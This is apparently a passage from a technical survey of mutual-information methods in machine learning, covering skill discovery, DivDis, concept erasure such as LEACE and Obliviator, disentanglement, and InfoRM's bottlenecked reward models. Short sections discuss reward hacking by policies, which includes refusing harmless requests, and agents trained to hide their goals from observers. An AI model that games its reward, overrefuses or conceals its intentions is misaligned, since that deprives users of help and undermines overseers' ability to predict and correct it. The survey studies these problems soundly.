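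Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited codes would miss useful behaviours. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved this in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They described each behaviour by the share of time it spends in each state, so a reward that depends only on the state is a weighted sum of these shares. The possible behaviours form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, because an agent can achieve any mixture of two possible sets of shares. For any such reward, one of the best behaviours lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward, so an ideal collection of skills would include all the corners.

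Maximising mutual information selects only some of them. I(S;Z) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's shares and the average over all skills. Any behaviour that lies closer to that average than the furthest ones do gets a probability of zero. Suppose a household robot can achieve the three behaviours below and any mixture of them:

| Behaviour | Kitchen | Lounge | Workshop | Divergence from the average (bits) | Probability |
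|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.447 | 1/2 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.447 | 1/2 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.064 | 0 |

The average of A and B is 45%, 45% and 10%. C is close to this average, so giving it any probability would lower the mutual information. If the owner later wants the robot to spend as much time as possible in the workshop, C is the best behaviour, at 20% compared with 10% for both learned skills.

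The shortfall can be far larger in bigger worlds. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, barring certain coincidences in the geometry, the objective yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 4¹⁰ corners, or about a million, but no more than ten distinct skills. Any extra codes duplicate skills the agent already has.

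The same paper also proves that the average of the skills is the best place to start learning from if an adversary chooses the reward, even though the skills may be incomplete. This is because the average that maximises the information also minimises the divergence from the furthest behaviour, which is a standard fact about channel capacity. In the example, all of the robot's behaviours are within 0.447 bits of the average of A and B. By comparison, A and B are each 0.5 bits from C, and B is 2.1 bits from A.

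This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The proof measures the effort of adapting by the divergence between the old and new shares of time, and it assumes that the agent can adjust those shares directly. Real agents adjust the weights of a network, and they have to explore to learn how a change in weights alters where they go. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. The guarantee also concerns the worst-case reward, whereas a designer may care more about the rewards people are likely to choose.

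### Adding distance

One remedy is to replace mutual information, which ignores distance, with a quantity that measures it. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that earlier methods learn skills that cover little ground because mutual information is defined using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Skills that reach eight nearby cells then get a different score from skills that reach eight distant rooms.

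This needs a measure of distance between states. For camera images, comparing pixels is of little use, since a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room. Park and colleagues use the smallest number of steps that it takes to get from one state to another. After some simplification, their method learns a map φ that gives each state a position, and treats the code z as a direction on that map:

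maximise E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z], where |φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart.

The reward at each step is the progress made in the direction z. Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z, so an agent can earn at most 2 by moving to a cell two steps away but up to 25 by reaching a room 25 steps away. The limit of one unit per step stops the map φ from exaggerating small movements. Because the map can't represent everything, it keeps the directions in which the agent can travel furthest. A walking robot therefore learns to run in all directions rather than producing every possible combination of leg positions.

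Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on simulated robots in five environments, and METRA covered the most ground in most of them. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone, although the researchers had coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. The agent can also reach a chosen goal without further training by picking the code that points from its current position on the map to the goal's.

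The number of steps is still a stand-in for what people want. A switch that cuts the power to a building may be one step from the starting point, while an empty field may be a thousand steps away. Distance on the map is also the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the smaller of the two step counts. If jumping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes fifty, the top and bottom can be at most one unit apart on the map. Park and colleagues note that this could be too restrictive where many transitions are hard to reverse.

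### Whether METRA left mutual information behind

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA's success doesn't show that mutual information is the wrong framework. (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning".) The analysis starts from how METRA is implemented. METRA is supposed to limit every step on the map to one unit, but the training procedure limits only the average squared length of the steps. On the ant robot, this average was 0.9884 after long training, while individual steps varied widely.

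With the looser constraint, the way METRA learns its map turns out to approximate a familiar critic bound on the information between the code and a transition from s to s′. Written with powers of 2, the bound is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[f(s,s′,z)] − E[log₂ E_z′[2^f(s,s′,z′)]], with f = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The first term rewards movement in the direction of the true code, and the second penalises movement that would also fit codes drawn at random. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's procedure for learning the map with this bound and got the same performance on the ant.

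The agent's reward is another matter. METRA rewards the agent with the first term only. With four codes for the four compass directions, a transition that moves the map position 1, 2 or 5 units the right way earns 0.83, 1.36 or 1.91 bits under the full bound, which can't exceed 2. Without the second term it earns 1, 2 or 5. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted part the anti-exploration term, and show that what remains is a lower bound on the difference between two amounts of information:

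I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′; φ(S′) − φ(S)).

Contrastive successor features (CSF), a simpler method based on this account, performed roughly as well as METRA on six tasks with ten random seeds. It was slightly worse at reaching goals with the humanoid and better on some other tasks. But CSF failed to discover skills on the ant when the omitted term was restored, so that the agent maximised the mutual information alone.

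So the reply supports much of METRA's diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues show that the successful method can be described with mutual information and needs no Wasserstein distance. But maximising the information between codes and transitions wasn't enough. The form of the critic was just as important, since three alternatives to the inner product ruined performance. Tschannen and colleagues found something similar for image representations, where the simplest critic gave the loosest bound and the best result. These methods therefore work partly because of the critic's form, which the information being estimated does not determine. Both METRA and the reply rely mostly on simulated robots moving about, and Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how CSF would cope with many objects, hidden information or randomness.

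### Using disagreement to expose ambiguity

In skill discovery, diverse behaviour is meant to prepare an agent for new tasks. Safety researchers instead use diversity to find out what a system has learned when the training data don't determine it.

Suppose engineers train a model to grade answers, using labelled examples in which every correct answer happens to sound confident and every wrong one sounds hesitant. The rules "approve correct answers" and "approve confident answers" fit these examples equally well. Ordinary training produces one grader, and the engineers can't tell from its training score which rule it follows. If they instead had two graders that both fit the examples but disagreed about confident wrong answers, they would at least know that the examples don't determine which rule a grader follows.

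DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), is designed to produce such a set. It gives one network several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training uses the labelled examples plus a collection of unlabelled ones from the setting where the system will work, and it minimises

Σᵢ (error of head i on labelled data) + λ₁ Σ I(Ŷᵢ;Ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(Ŷᵢ).

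Ŷᵢ is the prediction of head i on the unlabelled data, and the middle sum runs over pairs of heads. D is the divergence between how often a head predicts each label and how often the designers expect that label. Without this term, a head could reduce its mutual information with all the others to zero by always giving the same answer. Since there are only a few possible labels, the method can compute the mutual information directly from the heads' probabilities, without a neural estimator.

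Suppose the unlabelled answers fall into four equal groups: correct and confident, correct and hesitant, wrong and confident, wrong and hesitant. A head that follows correctness and a head that follows confidence agree on half the answers, and their mutual information is 0. Two heads that both follow correctness share 1 bit. Two heads that disagreed on every answer would also share 1 bit, because each head's verdict could be worked out from the other's, so the objective rewards independence rather than constant disagreement.

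A person then has to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues do this with a few extra labels, ideally for examples on which the heads disagree most, or by inspecting visualisations of what each head responds to. In the grading example, one label is enough, because if a confident answer is wrong, the head that approved it follows the wrong rule. Lee and colleagues report that the method found predictors that used the robust features in image and text problems where the training data also fitted a misleading rule.

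Independence doesn't guarantee that either head follows a rule that matters, however. Consider two heads that both classify the familiar kinds of answer correctly. For the two unfamiliar kinds, one head approves answers with an even number of words and the other approves those with an odd number. If even and odd lengths are equally common, each verdict pair again has a probability of 1/4:

| Pair of heads | Fit to the labelled data | Mutual information on the unlabelled data |
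|---|---|---|
| Correct / correct | Perfect | 1 bit |
| Correct / confident | Perfect | 0 bits |
| Even / odd length, for unfamiliar answers only | Perfect | 0 bits |

The objective gives the last two pairs the same score, so any preference for the useful one comes from the network, which may learn correctness or confidence more easily than an arbitrary mixture. In the last case, an extra label would not help, because the chosen head would still be right about unfamiliar answers only half the time.

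The mix of unlabelled data also matters. If 80% of the answers are familiar kinds, the heads for correctness and confidence agree 80% of the time and share 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits. The penalty would then push at least one of them away from its rule, even though the engineers need to compare those two rules.

The selection step is also hardest for the models safety researchers would most like to use it on, such as those that write proofs or code too complicated for people to check. Someone has to know the right verdict in a case where the heads disagree, and for these models that verdict may not be available. The system could still treat disagreement as a warning and pass the case to a person or decline to act, but it would get no warning when both heads make the same mistake.

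### Codes for a language model's responses

The skill-discovery reward can be applied to language models by adding a code Z to the prompt X. The objective is I(Z;Y|X), where Y is the response, and the reward is log₂ q(z|x,y) − log₂ p(z), where q is a discriminator that predicts the code from the prompt and response. Varied responses are useful when a model gets several attempts at a problem or when testers are looking for rare failures. If each of eight attempts has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94% when the attempts are independent, but only 30% when the model repeats the same solution.

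As with the eight neighbouring cells, the model could begin its response with a different word for each code and then write the same solution each time. The discriminator would identify every code and the model would earn its 3 bits, but the chance of success would still be 30%.

Showing the discriminator only the final answer would remove this trick, but the objective would then reward different answers. If eight codes and the answers shared 3 bits of information, no two codes would ever lead to the same answer. On a question with one correct answer, at most one code could lead to it. A designer who wants eight different routes to a correct answer has to reward correctness separately and show the discriminator the route without the wording, which requires deciding what makes two routes different.

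## Minimising information to make a representation independent of an attribute

DivDis lowers the mutual information between two predictors so that a person can choose between them. More often, researchers minimise the information between a representation and an attribute that later decisions should ignore. An employer may want scores that don't depend on an applicant's sex, and a hospital may want to share patient data without revealing who has a particular disease. An engineer may want an image classifier to ignore which camera took the picture, so that it still works with a new camera. Interpretability researchers remove a concept from a language model to test whether the model was using it.

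### What zero information guarantees

Let Z be a representation of the input and S the attribute. If I(Z;S) = 0, then Z has the same distribution in every group, and so does any decision based on Z alone. If S is sex, a bank that sees only Z will approve the same share of men and women, even if it wants to discriminate and has unlimited computing power. Fairness researchers call equal approval rates demographic parity.

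Training rarely reduces I(Z;S) to exactly zero, but Pinsker's inequality limits how much the groups can still differ. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is D nats, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). When two groups are equally large, I(Z;S) is the average divergence between each group's distribution and the overall one. Each group's approval rate is therefore within √(I/2) of the overall rate, with I in nats, and the two groups' rates differ by at most √(2I). The probability of correctly guessing a person's group from Z is at most 1/2 + √(I/2).

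| Information about the group (bits) | Largest gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Highest accuracy in guessing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.2 | 68.6% |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 55.9% |
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 51.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 | 50.6% |

Reducing the information by a factor of 100 reduces these limits only by a factor of 10, so a value that looks negligible can still allow a noticeable gap. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be small even when a few people's attributes are fully revealed. If a representation states the sex of one person in a hundred and reveals nothing about the rest, the information is 0.01 bits. That may be acceptable for fairness, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the people whose sex is revealed.

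### Training against an adversary

The most common method trains an encoder against an opponent. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied it to tweets:

1. An encoder turns a tweet into a vector.
2. A classifier uses the vector for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet is positive or negative.
3. An adversary uses the same vector to predict an attribute of the writer, such as race.
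4. The adversary learns to predict better, but a "gradient reversal" layer flips the sign of its training signal on the way back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make it predict worse.

The adversary acts as the decoder in Barber and Agakov's lower bound on mutual information, and *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) uses this bound to derive the method as a mutual-information penalty. Because it is only a lower bound, the representation may still depend on the attribute even if the adversary fails to predict it.

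Elazar and Goldberg tested how much this matters in practice. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and trained the encoder until the adversary did about as well as guessing. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the vectors. When the attribute was race, the labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

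| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, without adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, adversarial training reduced accuracy by only about two points, although it appeared completely successful when judged by the adversary's own score. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 63.1% means the vectors carried at least 0.05 bits of information about race. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for the sentiment and race pair rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

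Strengthening the adversary only sometimes reduced leakage. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave it more weight and used several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced leakage from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. When they made the data less balanced, so that 80% of the tweets in each sentiment class came from one racial group, larger adversaries increased leakage.

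The encoder and the adversary change together during training, so the encoder only has to prevent the current adversary from predicting the attribute. Training a new classifier on the fixed representation tests whether the attribute can still be predicted. Elazar and Goldberg recommend this check for any adversarially trained representation, preferably on new data.

### Penalising an upper bound

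An upper bound avoids relying on the adversary's skill. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, obtain one by expanding the mutual information with the chain rule:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) + I(Z;S|X).

The last term is zero because the encoder sees only X. The middle term is I(Z;X|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), and H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows both the representation and the attribute. A decoder p(x|z,s) that tries to rebuild the input from the two can only overestimate that uncertainty, so

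I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) − E[log₂ p(x|z,s)].

Training minimises the right-hand side along with the error on the main task. Each bit that the representation Z stores about the input increases the right-hand side, but the increase is offset if that bit helps the decoder. The decoder already receives the attribute, so storing it in Z increases the right-hand side with no offset.

For example, suppose each record consists of two independent fair bits, a person's sex and whether they have a degree. If Z stores only the degree, the formula gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits about sex. If Z stores both, it gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit. A poor decoder that ignores Z would raise the result for the degree-only case from 0 to 1 bit, which overestimates the information about sex but is safer than underestimating it.

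I(Z;X) is itself hard to compute, so Moyer and colleagues approximate it by comparing the encoder's noisy outputs for pairs of inputs. H(X|S) is a constant that training can ignore, but its value is unknown for real data. A designer can therefore see that the bound is falling but not whether it is close to zero.

Moyer and colleagues tested the method on 45,222 US census records, with gender as the attribute. They trained new classifiers on the finished representations:

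| Method | Accuracy on the main task | New classifier's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Upper bound | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder, an earlier non-adversarial method | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 88.8% |

The upper bound gave the best result, but a classifier could still predict gender from its representation with accuracy well above the majority rate. On a smaller set of 1,000 German credit records, the methods did about equally well. Moyer and colleagues also could not reproduce the low leakage originally reported for the adversarial method. They acknowledge that their test classifier may have been stronger, which would again mean that the earlier figure depended on the strength of the classifier used to measure leakage.

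### Erasing what linear classifiers can use

Another approach edits the representations of a finished model instead of training a new one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that three statements about a representation are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function.
- Every group has the same average representation.
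- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

So an eraser only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does this with the smallest mean squared change. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, then removes the directions that are correlated with the attribute, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups whose averages differ by d, and data with mean μ and invertible covariance matrix Σ, the result is

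r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and only the first has different averages in the two groups. LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, which keeps more of the original than replacing it with a constant would.

The guarantee does not cover predictors that use the numbers in other ways. Three simple cases show the difference, each with equally many men and women and a single number in the representation:

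| Men's value | Women's value | What LEACE does | Best guess of sex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Replaces every value with 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −1 or +1, equally often | Nothing | 100%, by squaring the number |
| 0 | +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −9 | Nothing | 100%, by checking whether it is 0 |

In the last two cases the averages are already equal, so LEACE removes nothing, but the number still contains a full bit of information about sex. In the last case, even the order of the values is informative, since a random woman has a higher value than a random man 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings, which the guarantee doesn't cover because ranking is not a convex loss.

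Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model from 2018. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified a given profession for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But a new profession classifier trained on the erased representations had a gap of 0.158, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared.

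LEACE is more clearly useful as a tool for studying models. Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of several language models to remove linear information about parts of speech. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also destroyed other useful information. Someone who used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

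The same limits apply to some methods that steer a generative model by altering its internal activations. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a concept's direction from standardised activations is a special case of LEACE. A model steered this way could still use information about the concept that is encoded nonlinearly.

### Two harmless pieces that reveal a secret

Even perfect independence guarantees less than it may seem to when a predictor has another source of information. The two binary digits that reveal a coin toss only when compared are an example. Write S for the hidden bit, which could equally be a patient's attribute, U for the random digit, and V = U XOR S for the other digit, which is 0 if U and S are equal and 1 if they differ. Each digit is independent of S, but together they determine it:

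I(U,V;S) = I(U;S) + I(V;S|U) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

If a hospital gives U to one company and V to another, testing each release separately will find no leak, because neither reveals anything about a patient's attribute on its own. If the companies merge, they can combine U and V to recover every patient's attribute. Testing pairs isn't enough either. If nine digits are independent coin tosses and a tenth combines all of them with S, it takes all ten to learn anything about S, and together they determine it exactly. The test has to cover all the data the later predictor will have, including data from other sources.

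Some proofs exclude the XOR case by assumption. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) splits a network's output into a part that should hold all the information about the label and a part that should hold none. Its proof assumes that knowing the second part never makes the first more informative about the label. XOR violates this assumption, because knowing the second part raises the first part's information about the label from 0 to 1 bit.

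The same effect may explain why the gender gap returned after LEACE. A number in the representation could be high for female nurses and male surgeons, and low for male nurses and female surgeons. If these four groups are equally common, the number does not predict sex overall, so LEACE does not remove it. But a profession classifier can recognise nurses from the rest of the representation, and among nurses the number does predict sex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removing an attribute overall from removing it separately within each value of the task label.

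### What independence costs

Independence has a price when the attribute is correlated with the target, Y. If I(Z;S) = 0, the chain rule gives

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y|S) ≤ H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S).

The representation has to give up at least as many bits about the target as the attribute carries about it, however good the encoder.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a representation is independent of group membership, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. A lender that uses an independent representation must approve the same share, q, of both groups. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.6| in A and at least |q − 0.3| in B, so the two rates add up to at least 0.3. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes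 that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference, here 15%. If the lender approves 45% of each group and makes as few mistakes as possible, it turns down 15% of A who would have repaid and lends to 15% of B who will not.

The loss of information looks small, because when the groups are equally large, knowing the attribute removes only 0.067 of the 0.993 bits of uncertainty about repayment. But equal approval rates cause errors that more data or a better network can't remove.

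Whether they are really errors depends on the labels. If the difference between groups comes from biased records, for instance because police watched one neighbourhood more closely than another, a prediction that disagrees with the records may be closer to the truth. If the difference is real, the designer has to decide whether equal approval rates are worth the mistakes. Accuracy parity instead requires equal error rates across groups, which allows a perfect predictor. Independence within each value of the target, I(Z;S|Y) = 0, also allows a perfect predictor. However, the representation can then reveal as much about the attribute as the target does, which may suit a lender but not someone who needs privacy.

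### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

Recent work has tried to extend erasure to nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can do it in general without destroying other content, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser that can't decode it can't identify which parts of the representation to remove.

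Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how far existing methods fall short. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on each erased BERT representation and recorded the highest accuracy, in percentage points above always guessing the majority group. These are the results for the best of the earlier erasers:

| Data and attribute | BERT fine-tuned for the task | BERT unchanged |
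|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet mentions someone; race | 12 | 12 |
| Sentiment of a tweet; race | 13 | 9 |
| Profession in a biography; gender | 14 | 8 |

The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought the classifiers close to chance in all of these tests. It replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures correlations between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, and it is easy to estimate from samples. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to lower HSIC and rearranging the encoder's output so that task information is easier to keep in the next round.

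Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek-LLM-7B's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions when profession labels were available during erasure. The loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, and is not necessarily inherent in the world. This can be only part of the explanation, because men and women are unevenly spread across professions, so the inequality above makes some loss unavoidable. The results do suggest that much of the loss with BERT was avoidable.

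Obliviator's success is also limited evidence of independence. An estimate of HSIC from finite data can miss dependence that is not smooth, which is the kind an encrypted attribute would produce. The trade-off also got worse when Akbari and colleagues made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data used for erasure.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for a formal guarantee. As in the method of Moyer and colleagues, a decoder receives the cleaned representation and the value of the concept, and must rebuild the original. Supplying a different value then steers the model. The guarantee holds if the cleaned representation is independent of the concept, which still has to be shown.

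### Independence among the factors themselves

All these methods need examples labelled with the attribute. Research on disentangled representations tries to do without labels, by making the numbers in a representation independent of one another. The hope is that each will then correspond to one real factor, such as an object's size or brightness, so that a person can read or change it separately. A common penalty is the total correlation,

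TC(Z) = Σ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z₁,…,Z_d),

which extends mutual information to more than two variables and is zero only if all of them are independent. For U, V and S in the XOR case it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, although every pair has zero mutual information.

Making the numbers in a representation independent doesn't determine which factors they represent. Suppose size a and brightness b are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. The numbers (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same curve. A decoder can undo the mixing and produce the same images with the same probabilities. But changing size alone changes both numbers, so neither represents size or brightness, and it is impossible to determine from any number of unlabelled images which pair is size and brightness.

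Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), states the result for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Another set of independent factors exists, all of which change when any one of the original factors changes. A representation that separates the original factors must therefore mix up the new ones. This makes disentanglement without labels impossible unless the model and the data favour the right factors for some other reason.

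Locatello and colleagues also tested how the methods work in practice, in a large experiment on several data sets. The methods produced the properties that their penalties encouraged, but the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Better disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. Someone who needs a particular factor to be separate will therefore probably need to provide at least some labels for it.

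### Agents that share or hide their goals

An agent's behaviour can also reveal something its designer would like to hide, or to make obvious. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, consider an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of a game, and another, Bob, who has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, to maximise

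expected reward + β × information about the goal.

The information is I(action; goal | state) if the observer sees Alice's actions, or I(state; goal) if the observer sees only where she is. β is positive if Bob is a partner, so Alice learns to make her goal clear, and negative if he is a rival, so she learns to conceal it.

For example, suppose a prize is five steps ahead of Alice and three steps to the left or right, with equal probability. She needs eight steps whichever route she takes. If she goes sideways first, every position after the start reveals the goal, and the average information is 1 bit. If she goes straight ahead first, the first five positions are the same for both goals and only the last three reveal it, which gives 3/8 = 0.375 bits. Both routes earn the same reward from the game, so the sign of β determines which one scores higher.

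In two simple games, Strouse and colleagues found that the second agent earned more reward when Alice's policy was cooperative and less when it was competitive. They suggest that human operators would find agents trained to share their intentions easier to understand and predict. The same code with a negative β would train an agent to be harder to predict.

Hiding a goal is also easier to guarantee than revealing it. If Alice's behaviour as a whole carries no information about her goal, no observer can guess the goal from that behaviour better than chance. But even if her behaviour carries a lot of information, Bob may be unable to decode it, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee for hiding depends on measuring the right variables. If Alice's goals differ only in the direction she walks round a ring of rooms, like the laps in skill discovery, I(state; goal) is zero, yet Bob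 can tell the goals apart by watching two consecutive steps.

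## Compressing what a reward model or a policy can use

An information bottleneck trains a representation to keep what it needs to predict a chosen target and discard as much else as possible, so designers don't have to name each attribute they want erased. Researchers have tried this on the reward models used to train language models, hoping that a reward model with less irrelevant information is harder to exploit.

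### The bottleneck and its variational form

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. Let X be the input, Y the target and Z a code computed from X. The objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z),

where β is the price of each bit that the code keeps about the input. An extra bit is worth keeping only if it adds more than β bits about the target. Some papers put β on the first term instead, as *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) does, and a large β then means little compression.

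Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace both terms with variational bounds. A decoder q(y|z) gives Barber and Agakov's lower bound on the first. The encoder adds noise of a known kind, so a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, gives an upper bound on the second:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(y|z)] − β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

H(Y) is constant, which leaves a prediction term and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the code from the prior.

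Usually the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. The penalty for one number is then ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. An encoder that always outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero penalty but conveys no information. An encoder could store one fair bit by using means of +0.95 and −0.95, both with σ = 0.3. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the number conveys almost exactly 1 bit, but the penalty is 1.73 bits because two narrow peaks are a poor match for the single broad peak of the prior.

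*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that in the deep version, the prediction depends on the input only through the code. The safety argument relies on this property.

### The case for compressing a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
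2. A reward model learns to give each response a score, so that the probability of choosing response w over response l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
3. Reinforcement learning trains a language model, the policy, to write responses with high scores.

The policy may find responses that score well without being good, which is reward hacking. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the examples of meaningless repetition, straying from the question and refusing harmless requests. They blame reward models that rely on features that only happened to accompany people's choices in the training data. With a bottleneck, the score depends only on the code. If the code is independent of a feature, the score is too, and the policy gains nothing by changing that feature alone.

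Mutual information depends on how the inputs are distributed, which is a weakness here because the penalty averages over the training responses, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses unlike them. If no training response repeats a sentence forty times, the way the code responds to such repetition does not affect the penalty, and training leaves it undetermined. Compression can therefore stop a reward model from rewarding irrelevant variation that was present in the training data, but it guarantees nothing about new kinds of response.

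### InfoRM's loss and first tests

Miao and colleagues start from I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y), where S is the code and Y is the rater's choice. The second term counts only information about the response that doesn't help to predict the choice. It is never larger than I(X;S), so they penalise I(X;S) instead and maximise

log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − β [KL(p(s|x_w) ‖ r) + KL(p(s|x_l) ‖ r)].

Here x_w is the prompt with the chosen response, and x_l is the prompt with the rejected response. The code s has up to 128 numbers. A language model with an extra output layer computes their means and standard deviations, the method samples s from that distribution, and a small network g turns s into a score. The first term is the ordinary ranking loss, so the bottleneck adds only the sampling noise and the penalty.

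The first test used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, so that the "true" score was known. This model labelled pairs of responses, and in one version of the data the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on these data and a policy against each one. With an ordinary reward model, the true score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

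Flipping 25% of the labels at random is a severe test, since each label then carries at most 1 − h(0.25) = 0.19 bits about the true choice. But compression handles this kind of error best, because nothing in a response predicts the flips, and memorising them uses up bits without helping on new data. The test can't show what happens when raters are consistently wrong, because the stand-in's verdicts count as the truth.

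The second test used human comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which InfoRM's policy won and lost; the rest were ties. The KL penalty keeps the policy's word-by-word probabilities close to those of the language model before reinforcement learning.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts (not used in training) |
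|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 |
| Ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 |
| Reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 |

InfoRM came out ahead in every comparison, though only barely against WARM on the unfamiliar prompts. On data like its training data, it predicted human choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (73.7% and 73.6% on helpfulness). On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was right 46.9% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary model. This fits the claim that compression matters mainly when inputs differ from the training data.

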